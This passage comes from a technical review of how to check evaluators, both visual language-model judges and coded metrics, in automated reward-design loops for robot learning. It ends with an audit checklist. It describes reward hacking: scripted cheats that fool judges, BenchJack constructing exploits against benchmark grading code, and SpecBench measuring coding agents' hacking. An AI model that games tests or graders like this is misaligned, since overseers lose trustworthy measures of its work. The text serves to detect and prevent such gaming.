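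An appendix table that seems to report a repeat of the experiment with a weaker model looks like a projection, so it should not count as a replication. Its times, context sizes and costs equal the original values multiplied by 1.15, 1.3 and 0.32, respectively, and the text describes lowering the success rates.

In this test, the full system cost less than the version without gates. Gates detect broken code, but Li and colleagues state that passing them does not guarantee a correct policy. Only tests on real robots exposed the weakness of one policy, which was trained in a simulator called MJLab. It lifted a box in every simulated attempt but in only two of ten real attempts, while policies trained for the same task in three other simulators succeeded eight times out of ten.

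### How does it score rollouts with known results?

Before a search starts, the team can test the evaluator on rollouts whose outcomes they already know. For the button task, the known successes could come from Meta-World's hand-scripted controllers. For a new task, someone may have to write a controller or steer the robot by hand.

The known failures should include scripted cheats, such as an arm that hovers in front of the button and hides it. It is also worth including an arm that taps the button and lets it spring back, or one that punches it at full speed. The designer then has to decide whether these behaviors count as failures before a policy learns them.

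Testing the judge on scripted rollouts of good behaviour and known cheats exposes a judge that rejects the good behaviour or accepts a cheat. The test takes some scripting but no policy training, and it misses cheats that nobody has thought of. If the judge correctly rejects all 20 rollouts of a cheat, it might still accept up to about 14% of such rollouts (at 95% confidence). The result is also little evidence about other cheats, so ten rollouts of each of five cheats are more useful than 50 of one.

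Some evidence supports testing an evaluator on scripted cheats before the search. Scripted policies exposed the flaw in HumanoidBench's reference reward, and RoboRewardBench tests judges on known failures. For software agents, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes BenchJack, which analyses a benchmark's grading code and constructs exploits against it. However, none of the revision-loop studies covered here reports testing its visual judge this way, so the check is reasonable but untested for these loops.

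### Do two evaluators help?

Suppose a loop trains 1,000 policies, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong. A judge that passes 90% of the right policies and 10% of the wrong ones will pass 90 of each. Half the policies it passes are therefore wrong, even though it judges 90% of all policies correctly.

Suppose the loop adds a coded metric with the same error rates and accepts a policy only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, 81 good policies and 9 bad ones remain, so 90% of the accepted policies are good. However, the loop now rejects 19 of the 100 good policies instead of 10.

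If the two evaluators make exactly the same errors, the second one changes nothing. The table also shows what happens between these extremes, using a simple model in which the metric copies the judge's verdict on some policies and decides independently on the rest:

| Share of verdicts copied | Right policies accepted | Wrong policies accepted | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 9 | 90% |
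| One in five | 83 | 25 | 77% |
| Half | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| All | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Even a small overlap between two evaluators' errors removes much of the benefit of using both. Prompt-to-Policy pairs a coded metric with a visual judge. Their errors should overlap less than those of two visual judges, because the metric uses simulator states and the judge uses images. Both can still be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken task description.

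The share of passing policies that are correct also depends on how many policies are correct in the first place. If half are, 90% of the policies that a single judge with these error rates passes are correct. If only 1% are, that share is 45% even when two independent evaluators must both pass a policy. Hard tasks, where few policies are correct, therefore need stricter evaluators, but rejecting a correct policy also does the most harm there.

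A team can measure how often both evaluators wrongly pass the same failure by running them on 50 known failures. If each wrongly passes 10% of the failures and their errors are independent, both should pass about 1 failure in 100. Three or more shared passes among the 50 would be unlikely (about a 1% chance) and would suggest a common fault.

### What can a judge kept out of the search add?

Researchers can also keep a second judge out of the search and use it only to score the results. The search then cannot select directly for that judge's errors. SpecBench, also described in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, makes a similar comparison for coding agents. It measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's results on visible tests and on held-out ones.

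If the search score rises in a revision loop while the held-out judge's score stays flat, the policies may be fitting the judge used in the search. A rise in both scores is weaker evidence of real improvement, because the judges may share a fault, as when the text models' refusals also fooled GPT-4.1.

Scoring the results with a held-out judge takes one extra set of model calls. This check loses its value if the team keeps adjusting the reward-revision loop until the held-out score improves, because the team is then optimizing for that judge's score too.

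### Does the evaluator rank rollouts as people do?

Pass-or-fail checks do not show whether an evaluator can choose between two fairly good policies. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure that can help with this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of rollouts with the ranking that a reward function gives them by total reward:

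$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement.

In an example from the paper, a reward gives a car 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. These four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking agrees with the person's on the other five, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

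The coefficient needs neither a reference reward nor a trained policy for each candidate. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the coefficient, which depends only on order. The same formula can test a judge if the judge's scores replace the total reward. Without ties, the coefficient equals twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus 1, so GPT-4.1's 74% agreement on Gran Turismo corresponds to about 0.48 and the 79% agreement between people to about 0.57. We should not expect a judge to agree with people much more than they agree with each other.

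A fairly high coefficient can hide a serious error. Suppose a judge and a person each rank 12 rollouts, which form 66 pairs. They agree on the order of the 11 honest rollouts, but the judge ranks the one cheating rollout first and the person ranks it last. Only the 11 pairs that include the cheating rollout disagree, so the coefficient is again 0.67, yet a search would choose that rollout. The top of the ranking should therefore be checked separately.

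#### The user studies

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners on a 4×4 version of the hunger-and-thirst grid. Participants saw a ranking of 12 rollouts and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the function that trained better policies in 65% of choices with the reward functions alone, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

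The ranking came from the task's own metric instead of an expert, and the same metric determined which choice was right. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking behind it is reliable, but it doesn't show how reliable an expert's ranking would be.

In a follow-up using real human preferences, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, using one expert's choices on 15 pairs of videos. All participants saw the total reward for each video, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

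The published average and standard error for the group of five imply that one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did, so one more successful reward would have narrowed the gap considerably. The coefficient also saved participants little work, since they adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

The number of comparisons needed may depend on the task. In the grid, coefficients from 12 rollouts correlated highly with those from 1,200. In Gran Turismo, it took about 100 pairwise preferences for the coefficient to predict clearly better than chance which reward would train the preferred agent. Each search there collected at most 40, so screening rewards with the coefficient before training probably helped little. Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing rollouts that differ visibly in behaviour, because similar rollouts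 may all fail to show the same fault.

### What does human review of the selected policy catch?

Having a person watch every policy would remove most of the benefit of automation. In the Gran Turismo system, a person reviews only the policy the judge selects. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, and the search had no numerical measure of success.

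In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards. The system kept five, trained an agent on each, and had GPT-4.1 compare all ten pairs of agents. A statistical model turned these choices into a ranking. One member of the research team then watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments for the next round. A search lasted four rounds, so it required comments on only four of the 20 trained agents.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran ten searches with this system and ten with each of two alternatives. The first alternative trained a single reward per round and kept the human comments. The second kept the larger search but replaced the person with a language model. GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that beats top human players, set the standard for acceptable driving. A final agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

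| Version | Valid final agents | Finished races higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between ten valid agents and three, so human comments clearly mattered, but it could easily explain the difference between ten and eight. The comments came from one researcher, who both noticed faults and suggested changes, so the experiment does not show which helped more. Other reviewers might also be less effective.

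This kind of review catches a bad policy that the judge ranked first, but misses a good policy that the judge ranked low, because nobody watches it. Adding a randomly chosen rejected policy to each review might reveal such a mistake, but the study did not try this.

### Why must the evaluator stay fixed?

Each of these checks applies only to the version of the evaluator it tested. If the evaluator's prompt, model or code changes during the search, the earlier results may no longer hold. Qin, Wu and colleagues point out in their October 2026 survey, *Towards Agentic Robots*, that when agents can edit rewards, prompts, tools and data, an edit may change both the policy and the judge. They recommend allowing revisions to objectives, training recipes and experiments while keeping the measurements stable. In one system they describe, the program that runs the experiments controls the measurements.

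When the loop revises the reward and also rewords the judge's prompt, separating the new policy's effect on the score from the new prompt's effect requires stored rollouts from the old policy. Suppose the best policy scores 0.60 in one round, and the next policy scores 0.80 after both changes. If the old policy's rollouts score 0.75 under the new prompt, only 0.05 of the apparent gain of 0.20 came from the new policy.

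The Reward Design Agent has a version of this problem because it may reword a subtask during the search. In the package example, the new wording was stricter about hand contact, so a flat score could have hidden a real improvement. HARBOR separates the two roles better, since the agent that writes the reward must meet a target success rate. But an agent writes the code for the task's goal earlier, so a mistake in that code could carry over into the success rate.

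Keeping an evaluator fixed also preserves its faults, as with LEARN-Opt's analysers. If a team finds a fault, it should stop the search, repair the evaluator, and rescore the stored rollouts and known cases. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on software agents, warns that grading an old recording with new code is a new measurement, and is correct only if the new code reads the old file properly.

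Keeping the evaluator fixed requires little more than storing rollouts and version numbers. None of these studies compares revision loops that use a fixed evaluator with loops that use a changing one, so the case for keeping it fixed is based on reasoning rather than a direct test.

### An audit for a small team

The following audit combines these checks. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and its thresholds are rules of thumb. It requires about 150 viewings of short clips, which take two and a half hours at a minute each, plus time to script the cheats.

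1. Save the evaluator's model version, prompt, frame selection and metric code, then give it a blank video. If it returns a score instead of an error, the loop could grade policies whose recordings failed.

2. Have two people watch 20 rollouts using only the judge's frames. If either person answers "cannot tell" more than twice, improve the camera view or add simulator states. If both can tell but often disagree, make the instruction more precise.

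3. Run the judge and the coded metric on 20 known successes and 50 known failures, with ten rollouts from each of five cheats. An evaluator that passes fewer than 16 of the successes will probably discard too many good policies. If any cheat passes repeatedly, repair the evaluator before training. If both evaluators pass the same three or more failures, do not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

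4. Have the same two people separately rank 12 varied rollouts, including at least one cheat, and calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between them. A value below about 0.5 suggests that the task description leaves too much open. If the judge agrees with them much less than they agree with each other, use it to reject failures but not to choose among successes. If it ranks a cheat near the top, repair it whatever the coefficient.

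5. Run the search for five rounds without changing the evaluator. After each round, have one person watch three rollouts of the selected policy and three of a randomly chosen rejected one. If the selected policy is clearly wrong, or the rejected one is clearly better, stop and repair the evaluator.

6. Record 30 new rollouts each from the first round's winner and the final policy, using matching starting conditions. Show them in pairs to someone who does not know which is which, and to a judge kept out of the search. If the person prefers the final policy in at least 20 pairs, it has probably improved, since chance alone would produce that result only about 5% of the time. If the person's choices split evenly although the search score rose, the loop has probably improved only the score. If the held-out judge strongly prefers the final policy and the person does not, the two judges probably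 share a fault. Even if the person finds no failures in the final policy's 30 rollouts, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%.
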